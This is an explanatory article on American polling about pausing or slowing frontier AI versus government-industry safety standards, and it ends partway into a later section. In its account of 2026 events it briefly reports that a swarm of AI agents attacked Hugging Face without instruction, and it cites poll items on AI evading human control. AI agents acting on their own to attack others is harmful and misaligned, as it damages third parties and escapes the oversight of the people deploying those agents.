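# Pause AI or write the rules together? Public opinion on slowing AI development and on joint standard-setting by governments and companies

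## What are people being asked to choose between?

Public opinion on artificial intelligence (AI) includes how people feel about the technology and what they want governments and companies to do about it. Pollsters have studied it for more than a decade. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes a database of roughly 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies between 2014 and 2023. The dispute over speed and safety rules is mainly about frontier AI, which means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time and the work of building more capable ones.

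The dispute involves two separate questions: how fast AI development should go and who should write the rules for it. The polls can be read as showing that the public would rather have regulators and companies develop standards together than see a pause. This reading combines the two questions, so it helps to know what each option would require developers to do.

### The options, from loosest to strictest

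| Option | What it means | May a developer start building a stronger model? |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | No limits specific to AI; ordinary law still applies | Yes, at any time |
| Company rules | Each developer writes its own safety policy and polices itself | Yes, if its own policy allows it |
| Voluntary joint standards | Government and companies agree on requirements that no law enforces | Yes, though breaking the agreement may cost it its reputation |
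| Binding standards | The law obliges developers to meet stated requirements | Yes, once it meets them |
| Slowdown | Development continues at a reduced pace | Yes, but later or in smaller steps |
| Pause | A temporary halt to building more powerful systems, usually until a stated condition holds | Not until the halt ends |
| Permanent ban | A prohibition on building a class of systems, with no planned end | Never, for that class |

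A standard is a specific safety or security requirement, such as a test that a model must pass before release. Governments may require developers to meet it or only expect them to. Pollsters often use the word "guardrails" instead, which covers limits with or without legal force. Some also use "ban" for a temporary halt, so the exact wording of a question matters.

This rough ranking follows how much development each option would normally stop, but there are exceptions. A law that few models could satisfy would hold back more work than a mild slowdown, and a pause adopted by only one company would leave all its competitors free to continue.

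In co-development, government and companies draft standards together, regardless of who has the final say. It has no fixed place in the table because it specifies who drafts the standards but leaves open how strict they are. Jointly drafted standards can stay voluntary or become law, and a government and an industry could also negotiate a slowdown together.

### How the choice became a public question

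The idea of a pause reached a wide audience in March 2023 through the Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, according to Aguirre's *The Pause Letter* (2024). The organisers explained in the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that they did not want to halt AI research in general or withdraw products already on the market. No leading lab stopped training such systems. When the six months ran out that September, prominent signatories were calling for regulation, according to the headline of the institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023).

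In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government for tools to slow AI if needed, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). On 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, followed with a detailed plan. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being told to.

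Amodei wanted companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly, so that work on preventing harm could keep up and society would have more time to deliberate. Pacing, he wrote, "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". His plan had three steps:

- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with the access of an employee.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with government support where the law makes such coordination difficult.
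- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

He thought little of the 2023 proposal. In his view, nobody could have put the extra months to good use, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the failures of later ones.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the plan, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*. They supported a slowdown as the table defines it. Altman said progress would remain rapid, only "slower than it otherwise could be", as quoted in ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, went further in calling for international methods of deciding when development should "slow or stop". Mark Zuckerberg of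 Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown.

President Donald Trump rejected an AI slowdown on 13 September, arguing that the United States had to keep its lead over China and that "negative forces" were warning of things that would not happen. He told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). His point about China is a serious objection to a slowdown in one country alone, because if American developers eased off and Chinese developers did not, the lead would shrink and the dangerous systems might arrive anyway. Amodei's third step was meant to deal with this, but Forlini (2026), in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, found that neither president seemed interested.

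The White House obtained an agreement on voluntary standards. On 29 September Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers: controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that oversees the rest. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord created no legal duties, though its text leaves room for later laws, and Trump described it as "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) called the accord industry self-regulation. Amodei, who signed it, told reporters that it was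 only "a start".

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier. Amodei still considered a pause on AI development "infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that the benefits of AI are great, and that developers can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely.

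### Why the options overlap

People who agree that AI development should slow down may still disagree about who should write the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted Amodei's warning that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but objected to letting the industry police itself. A respondent who shares Karpf's view could favour slower development and still oppose letting companies manage it. Amodei's second step combines common standards and speed limits in one proposal, so his supporters would struggle to say which of the two they had chosen. The accord is also hard to classify. The government convened it, which suggests joint standards, but the companies carry it out and no official can enforce it, which is close to company rules.

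Pauses and standards also overlap because if a government halts development "until systems are safe", somebody has to decide when they are safe, and on what evidence. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, studied how a treaty limiting AI might end. He wants an exit condition to be accurate, so that it tracks the real level of risk even when companies with money at stake try to game it, and verifiable, so that nobody can dispute whether the parties have met it. These aims conflict because progress in safety research is hard to measure unambiguously. One option he considers is to let development resume once a council of experts judges that methods for keeping advanced AI under control work, which would in effect make the council's judgement a safety standard.

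A pause with a fixed end date, like the six months proposed in 2023, does not at first need a test for when to end. But Finke points out that developers who expect no renewal could spend the time preparing for a larger push afterwards. He recommends a fixed pause during which a new organisation writes the conditions for resuming development, so the pause would largely be time for writing standards. Only a permanent ban needs no exit test, but it still needs a definition of the systems it covers, and drafting one is much the same kind of work as writing standards.

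Pauses and slowdowns also overlap. Finke has in mind a cap on the computing power used to train a model. He notes that even a cap below current levels would not halt progress, because better data and algorithms would continue to improve the models.

Standards can stop a project, and Anthropic's delay is the clearest recent case. Amodei explained in his essay, in a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), that the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment (how reliably a model acts as its developers intend) and of security than it had at the time. It therefore moved pretraining from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would postpone again if necessary. At least one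 reader called the delay a pause. The case is limited evidence about standards in general, because Anthropic set this one itself and could lower it again. A law with the same standard would stop every developer that fell short.

Unlike standards, a pause would still stop development until a good test exists and a developer passes it. That difference may outweigh the similarities for someone who thinks the next generation of models could be dangerous, or who doubts that regulators will write a good test quickly.

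### How to read a poll

Pollsters question a sample, a small group that stands in for a whole population. Samples rarely match the population exactly, so pollsters weight the answers, counting some more heavily than others. If adults under 30 make up 20% of a country but only 10% of the sample, each of their answers counts double, and everyone else's count slightly less.

The margin of error shows how far a poll result may differ from the true figure because of chance in who is sampled. For a simple random sample of *n* people, the usual 95% margin on a share *p* is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a poll of 2,140 US adults in which 64% held that view. The formula gives a margin of at most 2.1 percentage points for that sample size, but the published margin is 2.9. Such gaps usually come from weighting and sampling methods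 that make the results less precise. This poll is about as precise as a simple random sample of 1,140 people.

The margin of error for the gap between two answers is larger than the margin for either answer alone. If 48% of 1,000 people choose standards and 44% choose a pause, each figure has a margin of about 3 points, but the gap has a margin of about 6, so a 4-point lead could be due to chance. These margins also don't account for bias from a slanted question.

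Labow's respondents came from a panel that NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, recruits by random sampling. Many cheaper polls use opt-in panels, made up of people who volunteered for online surveys. Weighting can correct such a panel's balance of age or education, but not differences the pollster hasn't measured. People who answer online surveys for small rewards may well see AI differently from people who never would. Any margin of error for an opt-in panel therefore depends on the assumption that the weights have removed such differences.

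The form of the question matters at least as much. A single-proposal question has people support or oppose one idea without offering an alternative. Dreksler and colleagues cite an international survey from October 2022 in which 67% of people wanted government and existing regulators to regulate AI applications, 67% wanted an independent AI regulator to, 64% wanted industry to, and 70% favoured co-regulation. These shares add up to 268%, so many people must have approved of several arrangements. Co-regulation led by three points, which is some evidence that people like joint arrangements, but the survey didn't measure what they would give up to get one or offer a pause as an alternative.

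A forced choice makes respondents pick between stated alternatives. In a July 2023 US survey, also in Dreksler and colleagues, voters read arguments for international and national regulation of AI; 41% preferred international rules and 24% preferred national ones. This format reveals priorities, and it is needed to support any claim that the public prefers one policy to another. But it works best when the alternatives exclude each other, and a pause can be combined with safety standards. Someone who wants development to stop until government and companies have agreed on standards could not express both parts of that view unless the pollster also offered "both" as an answer.

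## How many people want AI development slowed or paused?

Roughly two in three American adults say AI is developing too fast, and about as many support a pause when a pause is the only policy proposed. Several pollsters have found similar results, but none of these questions offered safety standards as an alternative.

### Is AI moving too fast?

The best evidence comes from two panels recruited by random sampling. In February 2026, the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan research organisation in Washington, asked its panel whether AI was advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. AP-NORC asked its own panel a similar question in late September, and *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) gives the complete figures.

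YouGov, which surveys members of an opt-in panel, asked about the pace of AI twice. In early May, The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked "How do you feel about the pace at which AI is advancing?" and offered three answers. Three weeks later, The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked "Do you think AI is advancing too quickly or too slowly?" and added "don't know" as an option.

| Pollster and dates (2026) | Reported by | Sample | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Unsure |
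|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 17–23 February | Gottfried and colleagues | 5,119 adults | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| YouGov, 9–11 May | The Economist/YouGov | 1,549 adult citizens | 71% | 27% | 2% | none listed |
| YouGov, 29 May–1 June | The Economist/YouGov | 1,604 adult citizens | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | Ortutay and Sanders | 2,140 adults | 64% | 27% | 8% | none listed |

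Few people want AI to move faster. The share answering "too slow" never exceeds 8%, however the question is worded. *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (RealClearPolling, 2026) describes a January 2026 Fox News poll in which 59% said AI was moving too quickly, 33% said the pace was right and 6% said it was moving too slowly.

The size of the majority is less certain, because it depends partly on how pollsters treat people who have no opinion. Between two YouGov polls taken three weeks apart in May, "too fast" fell by six points, "right pace" by five and "too slow" by one. These drops total 12 points, exactly the share that picked "don't know" when the later poll offered it. Some people without a settled view probably chose another answer in the earlier poll because it had no "don't know" option, so the drop in "too fast" isn't good evidence that Americans became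 less worried about AI.

For the same reason, the close match between Pew's 63% and AP-NORC's 64% is partly a coincidence. Pew recorded 16% as unsure, while AP-NORC's three answers leave only about 1% of respondents unaccounted for. Among people who gave an opinion, 75% answered "too quickly" in the Pew poll, compared with 65% in the AP-NORC poll. The gap could come from the seven months between the polls or from the wording, since Labow describes the AP-NORC result as a view of AI technology in the US specifically.

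Some pollsters get larger majorities by leaving out the current pace as an answer. In the 2025 Axios Harris 100 poll, 77% wanted companies to work on AI slowly and get it right first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs. The other 23% wanted quick development and would accept mistakes. People who were content with the present speed had to choose one of these. The slow option also promised good results, so people who thought slower work would be no safer couldn't say so. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) nevertheless presents the result as a public that would happily "hit the brakes".

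A Fox News poll of registered voters in December 2025 had a similar design. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports that 8 in 10 favoured a careful approach that manages the risks, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Most voters chose caution even when the alternative was presented as a way to compete with China, an argument Trump later used against a slowdown. However, "careful" is an easy word to agree with, and it doesn't specify how fast development should go.

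In January 2024, the survey company Verasight asked a more balanced question. It told respondents that some people want to speed AI up because it will improve lives and make economies richer, and that others want to slow it down because of safety risks and the threat to workers' livelihoods. Respondents then placed themselves on a seven-point scale. According to Verasight's *More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up*, 47% chose one of the three points on the slow side, 24% chose one of the three on the fast side, and 29% chose the midpoint. About half of those on the slow side chose the end of the scale, which meant they fully preferred slowing down.

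### Do people support a pause?

Pollsters began asking about a pause within days of the news coverage of the 2023 open letter. On 3 April that year, YouGov (2023) told 20,810 US adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter, citing "profound risks to society and humanity". It then asked whether they would support or oppose "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". In response, 69% supported a pause (41% strongly, 28% somewhat), 13% opposed it (4% strongly, 9% somewhat) and 18% were unsure. Before answering, respondents had heard the case for a pause but not the case against it.

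YouGov also tried three other versions of the question around that time and found 58% to 61% in favour and 19% to 23% against. Later that April, Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, tested whether a more neutral question would produce a similar result. Its question said that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, without giving the number, and briefly described what other technology leaders thought. It surveyed 2,444 US adults through Prolific, a paid-survey website. Rethink Priorities estimated how answers varied with traits such as age, sex, income and party, then weighted those estimates to match the US population. It estimated that 51% were in favour of a pause, 25% were against, 20% were neutral and 4% didn't know.

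Rethink Priorities suggests that its more neutral framing may explain the lower support. The inclusion of an opposing argument can't be the whole explanation, because one of YouGov's three versions also contained a statement of opposition and still found 60% in favour and 21% against. The different sample may also have contributed. Even the lowest estimate from 2023 had twice as many supporters as opponents.

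Two polls from 2025 asked about more powerful systems and attached a condition for ending the pause. Between 30 July and 4 August, Verasight told 1,509 adults that some experts had proposed temporarily halting work on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks "until stronger regulations are in place". Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* gives the full distribution:

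| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Strongly favour | 36% |
| Somewhat favour | 31% |
| Not sure | 17% |
| Somewhat oppose | 11% |
| Strongly oppose | 5% |

Supporters therefore outnumbered opponents by about four to one, 67% to 16%. The stated margin of error is 3.1 percentage points. Verasight recruits some panel members through random samples of addresses and phone numbers and others through online advertising, so the panel is partly random and partly opt-in.

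The other 2025 poll comes from the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the original pause letter. Its polling firm surveyed 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October. In *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), the institute reports that 64% supported an "immediate pause" on developing advanced AI until it is proven safe.

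Respondents had more information to consider than in a typical poll. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the full report by the polling firm Bryson Gillette, reproduces the descriptions they read. According to one, superhuman AI would far exceed the best human performance at almost every mental task, and many researchers think it could follow within months or weeks of AI that matches human experts. Respondents also read that supporters expect enormous benefits and critics fear extreme risks. The 64% is best read as the view of people who have just considered what such systems might do, unlike most Americans who answer a pollster's call.

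### Why "too fast" does not mean "pause"

About 64% say AI is developing too fast and about 67% support a pause, but these totals don't show how many gave both answers. If both figures held for one population at one time, anywhere from 31% to 64% of it could have given both answers.

People who say AI is developing too fast may have different remedies in mind, and their worries vary. In the Pew survey, 71% expected AI to make their personal information less secure. In early May, YouGov (2026) found that 51% were very or somewhat worried about AI replacing jobs that they and their families depend on. In the poll three weeks later, only 22% agreed that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds a superintelligence, while 50% disagreed. A pause on building stronger models would directly address that last fear, but it would do much less for privacy or jobs, because companies could keep collecting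 data and replacing staff with existing models.

Many people who think AI is developing too fast also want technological progress. Ortutay and Sanders report that about half of adults called it extremely or very important for the government to promote technological innovation. Since 64% of the same sample thought AI was developing too fast, at least one adult in seven must have held both views. A slowdown would suit them better than a halt. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) summarizes its September poll as showing that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

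Some people support a pause without thinking that AI is moving too fast. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* describes a 2023 survey in which 49% of respondents called the pace of AI development too fast, 30% called it fine, 2.5% called it too slow and 19% were uncertain. When YouGov asked about a six-month pause in April of that year, 69% supported it. The two surveys used different samples and wording, so the 20-point gap is only a rough guide. A respondent could reasonably accept the pace so far but want a break before the next step, or be willing to go along with what a thousand technology leaders had asked for.

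People may also support a pause without caring much about it. In Rethink Priorities' poll, 51% supported a pause, but 72% said they worried only a little or not at all in their daily lives about AI's negative effects. In addition, 48% expected AI to do more good than harm, while 31% expected the reverse. Respondents give up nothing by supporting a pause, and Rethink Priorities warned that questions on such an unfamiliar topic may produce "pseudo-opinions". By 2025 the subject was more familiar and the answers may have been firmer, but still only 36% of adults in Verasight's poll were strong supporters.

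Given the majorities for a pause, a government that announced one would still probably begin with more public approval than opposition, at least in the United States. It is unclear how well that approval would hold up against a campaign about lost jobs or China's lead.

### The rules inside the pause questions

Verasight asked about a pause that would last until stronger regulations existed, so its question combined support for a pause with support for regulation. Some people who said yes may have mainly wanted a halt and seen regulation as a reasonable way to end it. Others may have mainly wanted regulation and accepted a halt as a way to get it. People who wanted development to stop permanently could also have said yes because it was the closest available answer. The 67% who said yes would include all three groups, and the results don't distinguish between them.

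Two in three Americans supported stopping the development of very powerful AI until the rules caught up. This fits poorly with the claim that the public prefers standards to a pause, since development would normally continue while regulators and companies wrote standards together. But the result does not show support for a pause without rules either, because respondents were not asked about one.

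The Future of Life Institute's condition, proof of safety, also depends on a standard, and the question left open who would set it. If companies could certify their own systems, the pause might end quickly. Supporters of the proposal may have pictured very different arrangements.

The 2023 questions come closer to measuring support for a pause alone. YouGov's asked about a six-month pause and did not mention new rules, but it did not specify who would do the pausing. Rethink Priorities found that Democrats favoured regulation by a federal agency more than others did, but that support for a pause did not vary with party. It suggested that some respondents might have imagined companies stopping voluntarily.

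Two of these surveys also asked the same people about regulation in a separate question. Rethink Priorities estimated that 70% wanted a federal agency to regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines, 19 points more than supported a pause. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development, nine points more than supported the pause. A similar share wanted AI treated like medicines, with extensive testing before release, and 12% opposed strong regulation. According to Bryson Gillette, the three most popular approaches among adults as a whole were all forms of regulation rather than a pause.

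Single-proposal questions can offer no better support for the claim than these gaps. The nine-point gap is the stronger evidence because it comes from an organisation that campaigns for a pause. The gaps show that more people accept regulation than accept a pause, but not that people would choose regulation over a pause. At least 37% of the sample must have supported both, since 73% supported regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause.

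Those people may have wanted a halt first and slow, regulated development afterwards. FDA-style regulation is also demanding. A drug company can continue its research, but it can't sell a new medicine until the agency approves it. A similar system for AI would let developers build stronger models but stop them from releasing any that failed the tests. That may be enough for people who mainly worry about untested products reaching the public, but approval before release would come too late for those who fear what a model could do inside the company that built it, as in the Hugging Face attack.

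Pollsters could measure how the conditions attached to a pause affect support by splitting a sample at random. They would ask half about a pause until stronger regulations are in place, and the other half about a pause of the same systems for a fixed period. If support were much higher in the first group, the promise of rules would account for a large part of the pause's popularity.

### Has opinion moved since 2023?

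Americans have become more negative about AI over the past year. In polling by Gallup and Bentley University, the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, nearly the same as the 40% in 2023 (Gallup, 2026). Another 52% in 2026 thought it does equal amounts of harm and good. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also found in March 2026 that a growing number of Americans thought AI was doing more harm than good in their daily lives.

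YouGov's figures suggest a larger change since 2023. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) reports that negative views of AI in YouGov's polling rose from 34% to just over 50% in three years. Gallup and YouGov both find that opinion is now negative, but they differ on whether it has worsened since 2023. The middle answer in Gallup's question may partly explain the difference, because people who have grown uneasy about AI but still find it useful can keep choosing "equal amounts", and the trend won't show that their views have changed.

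A change in how people feel about AI is weak evidence of which policies they want. People can come to dislike AI because it threatens their jobs or annoys them, without wanting to halt the training of new models.

Polls from different years asked different questions about the pace of AI development, so the apparent trend depends on which polls are compared. Comparing the 49% who said "too fast" in the 2023 AIMS survey with Pew's 63% in 2026 would suggest a rise of 14 points. But another 2023 poll, by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, found 72% in favour of slowing AI development and 8% in favour of speeding it up. Comparing that 72% with Pew's figure would suggest a fall. The two 2023 results differ from each other by more than the AIMS and Pew results do.

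Polls in 2023 and 2025 found similar support for a pause, but they asked different questions. In YouGov's poll of April 2023, 69% supported a six-month pause on "some kinds" of AI. The two polls from 2025, which found 67% and 64% support, asked about an open-ended halt on far more powerful systems. They also came before the events of 2026, when company leaders began calling for a slowdown and the president rejected one. YouGov could find out whether support has changed by asking its 2023 question again, word for word.

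## What do people choose when a pause competes with safety standards?

When American voters choose between mandatory safety standards and a temporary ban on more powerful AI, about three times as many pick the standards. Most pick the same ban when the only alternative is no regulation. Both results come from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters that comes closest to directly testing a pause against standards.

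### How standards, a ban and no regulation compare

The AI Policy Institute described three approaches to the most advanced AI systems:

- Under mandatory standards, companies would have to take safety and security measures for their most advanced models. These would include guardrails to prevent AI from helping to create bioweapons or evading human control.
- Under a ban, nobody could build systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe.
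- Under no regulation, users would bear all the responsibility for illegal uses of AI.

Respondents compared two approaches at a time, in questions that mentioned risks and drawbacks such as cyberattacks and slower innovation. They preferred standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, standards to the ban by 66% to 21%, and the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%. The rest were unsure.

Standards therefore rank first, the ban second and no regulation last. Chance can't explain that order. The published margin of error is 4.2 points, so the 45-point lead of standards over the ban has a margin of about 7 points. The respondents came from opt-in panels, so the sample may also be biased, but only an enormous bias could reverse such a lead. In 2023 the institute had YouGov repeat some of its questions word for word, and the results were similar. That is a useful check on how the institute handles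 its data, but not on opt-in panels, because YouGov uses one too.

The AI Policy Institute also asked voters to choose between binding safeguards and weaker forms of oversight, and most chose binding safeguards. Voters preferred required review of the most capable models over voluntary review by 65% to 22%. They also preferred a formal review like the one for new drugs over a light-touch approach (68% to 20%) and government-led standards over company-led ones (62% to 24%).

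If the same people answered all three main questions, at least 44% of voters chose standards both times that option was offered, and at most 21% put the ban first. That would mean standards were the first choice of at least twice as many voters as the ban.

### The "ban" was close to a pause

The institute's report refers to "an outright ban" but explains that the ban was temporary, which makes it in substance a pause. The AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Toplines*, from a January 2025 poll, give the exact wording of an earlier version. Under that wording, building AI systems larger than existing ones would be illegal "for the time being", and developers could build more powerful ones only after further research had proved them safe.

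The heading "Ban" may still have put off respondents in January 2025, and anyone reading quickly could have missed that the ban would end. Others may have doubted that research could ever prove a powerful system safe, which would make the ban permanent. The same halt with a milder name or an easier condition for lifting it might have won more than 21% against standards.

However, the name seems to have reduced support only a little when the alternative was no regulation. In that case, 63% chose the ban, close to the 64% who supported an "immediate pause" until proof of safety in the survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025). The surveys used different samples and wording, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that support for a halt depends much more on the alternative offered than on the name.

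The AI Policy Institute concludes that people who chose the ban over no regulation were mostly rejecting unregulated AI. The results are consistent with this. If everyone answered both questions, at least 42% of voters chose the ban over no regulation but did not choose it over standards. However, the same answers could come from people who like a ban and like standards slightly more, because a forced choice doesn't measure how strongly someone prefers one option to the other.

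That distance matters if binding standards are not available. A voter who thinks little of voluntary promises like those in the White House accord may see the present situation as no regulation, so their realistic choice might be between a halt and no regulation. Respondents preferred the halt in that comparison by 46 points. The survey supports standards over a pause only if we assume the government will deliver the standards.

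### What the standards promised

The description of the standards may also have led more respondents to prefer them to a pause. The guardrails were supposed to prevent AI from helping to make bioweapons or evading human control. A respondent who believed this would have had little reason to want a pause, because the standards would have removed the main dangers a pause is meant to address.

It is much less certain that any real standard could do this. The institute's own summary of the case for regulation calls keeping AI under human control "an unsolved problem". If that is right, a strictly enforced standard would work much like a pause, while a lenient one would leave some of the danger. The survey didn't ask whether people would still prefer standards to a ban if the standards only reduced the risk.

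Another question in the survey suggests that many of these voters would accept a halt later. The AI Policy Institute asked whether companies should hold off building AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it, and 82% agreed while 8% disagreed. This halt is also conditional, but it would begin at a higher level of capability than the ban, which would have applied to anything more powerful than the systems of June 2026. At least 48% of voters must have both agreed with this statement and chosen standards over the ban.

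People tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements, and this one was presented without an alternative, so 82% probably overstates firm support. Still, many of the 66% who preferred standards apparently think that smarter-than-human systems would justify a halt, even though today's systems don't. Similarly, 86% wanted a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems, which suggests that voters want someone to be able to stop AI even if they don't want to stop it now.

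### When the ban is on a local data centre

The survey included similar choices about data centres, the large buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. Given a choice between a local data centre with no AI-specific rules and no data centre, 57% of respondents wanted no data centre and 21% would allow one. The institute then offered a data centre whose AI systems would be subject to guardrails covering safety, security, transparency, extreme risks and job protections such as retraining. The share wanting no data centre fell to 38%, and 47% accepted one.

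This is good evidence that some support for bans reflects a demand for rules, because only the alternative to the ban changed between the two questions. The nine-point lead for the regulated data centre is less certain than the other results. The margin of error on that lead is about 8 points if all 1,007 people answered, and larger if the institute asked only part of its sample, as it did on some other topics.

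Offering safety standards reduced support for a ban on more powerful AI far more than support for a ban on data centres. Support for the ban on more powerful systems fell from 63% to 21%, a third of its original level, while the ban on data centres kept two thirds of its support. A likely reason is that the standards applied to the AI, while many neighbours object to the building that houses it. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) attributes the backlash against data centres to a surge in electricity prices, which rules on bioweapons would not address.

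People who want a pause because AI might escape human control could be satisfied by standards that deal with control. But those who want one because AI threatens jobs or a way of life would need different rules, and might still want a pause if the standards covered only catastrophic risks.

### The same choice in January 2025

The institute had put the three main choices to voters once before. It surveyed 1,228 people between 19 and 21 January 2025 for Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy.

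| Choice | January 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Standards or no regulation | 73% to 7%, 20% unsure | 78% to 8%, 14% unsure |
| Standards or a ban | 58% to 20%, 22% unsure | 66% to 21%, 13% unsure |
| A ban or no regulation | 48% to 18%, 34% unsure | 63% to 17%, 20% unsure |

The options ranked in the same order both times, so the June result is unlikely to have been a fluke. The main change was that fewer people were undecided. When the alternative to a ban was no regulation, support for the ban rose 15 points, the share who were unsure fell 14 points, and support for no regulation barely changed. When the alternative was safety standards, support for the ban rose only one point and support for standards rose eight.

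Excluding undecided respondents, 74% preferred standards to a ban in January 2025 and 76% did in June 2026. On this measure, opinion hardly changed during a year and a half of rapid progress in AI. The comparison is imperfect because the later survey included only likely voters, who may have more opinions about policy than other people.

The standards also differed between the two polls. Under the AI Policy Institute's January 2025 wording, a company could release an advanced model only after a government oversight board certified that it had "properly accounted for extreme risks". The description of the 2026 option mentions no such board. Neither option in the earlier poll would have let a company sell a powerful model on its own assurance that the model was safe. The ban would have required proof of safety before developers built a more powerful model, and the mandates would have required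 official approval before they released one.

Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* interpreted the third result as showing that the public would rather halt AI development entirely than let it proceed unchecked. This slightly overstates the result, because the ban applied only to systems larger than existing ones, so companies could have continued to improve and sell smaller ones. Also, the 48% who chose the ban were the largest group but not a majority, though a clear majority chose it by June 2026.

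Both polls came before the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 and the calls for a slowdown that followed in September. Opinion may have shifted a lot since then, though there is some evidence against it. The Quinnipiac University Poll found in late September that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. But opposition to local data centres rose from 65% to 72% over the same period.

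### Stop or slow down?

The AI Policy Institute did not offer a slowdown as a choice, but Quinnipiac did. Between 24 and 27 September 2026, it asked 1,202 US adults to pick one of four options for what AI companies in the United States should do. In that poll, which had a margin of error of 3.5 points, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down. The remaining 23% chose one of the other two options or gave no opinion.

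Support for a halt has therefore ranged from about a fifth to nearly two thirds, depending largely on what else people could choose:

| Pollster and date | Form of the halt | Alternative shown | Support for the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | Immediate pause until proof of safety | None | 64% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Ban until research proves safety | No regulation | 63% |
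| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Stop until safety can be evaluated | A slowdown and two other options | 30% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Ban until research proves safety | Mandatory standards | 21% |

The difference between 30% and 21% is harder to interpret than the larger gaps. Quinnipiac's condition was easier to meet, since a developer can evaluate a system without proving it safe, and "stop" may sound less severe than "ban". Its poll also came after the Hugging Face attack. Any of these could have raised support for a halt, and we can't separate their effects using these two polls.

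Most people in the September CBS News poll worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but the poll also found a preference for slowing AI development over stopping it. A majority can fear uncontrolled AI without wanting a halt, even though that fear is probably the strongest reason for a pause.

In Quinnipiac's poll, 38% of adults were very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and another 35% were somewhat concerned. Only 30% wanted to stop AI development, so at least 8% were very concerned about survival and still chose a milder option. They may have thought a halt wouldn't work, or that careful development could deal with the danger.

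In Quinnipiac's poll, 52% of respondents were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents. Since a halt would not affect existing models, someone who mainly fears misuse has a good reason to prefer security rules. CBS News found that Americans were optimistic about the scientific advances AI could bring, which is another reason for moderation.

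### A survey where slowing down came last

One survey seems to contradict the idea that people want slower development. *Public Perspectives on AI Governance* (Short and Casper, 2025) reports a March 2025 survey of 300 working-class adults in California, Illinois and New York. Participants rated how strongly they supported each of 18 specific AI policy proposals.

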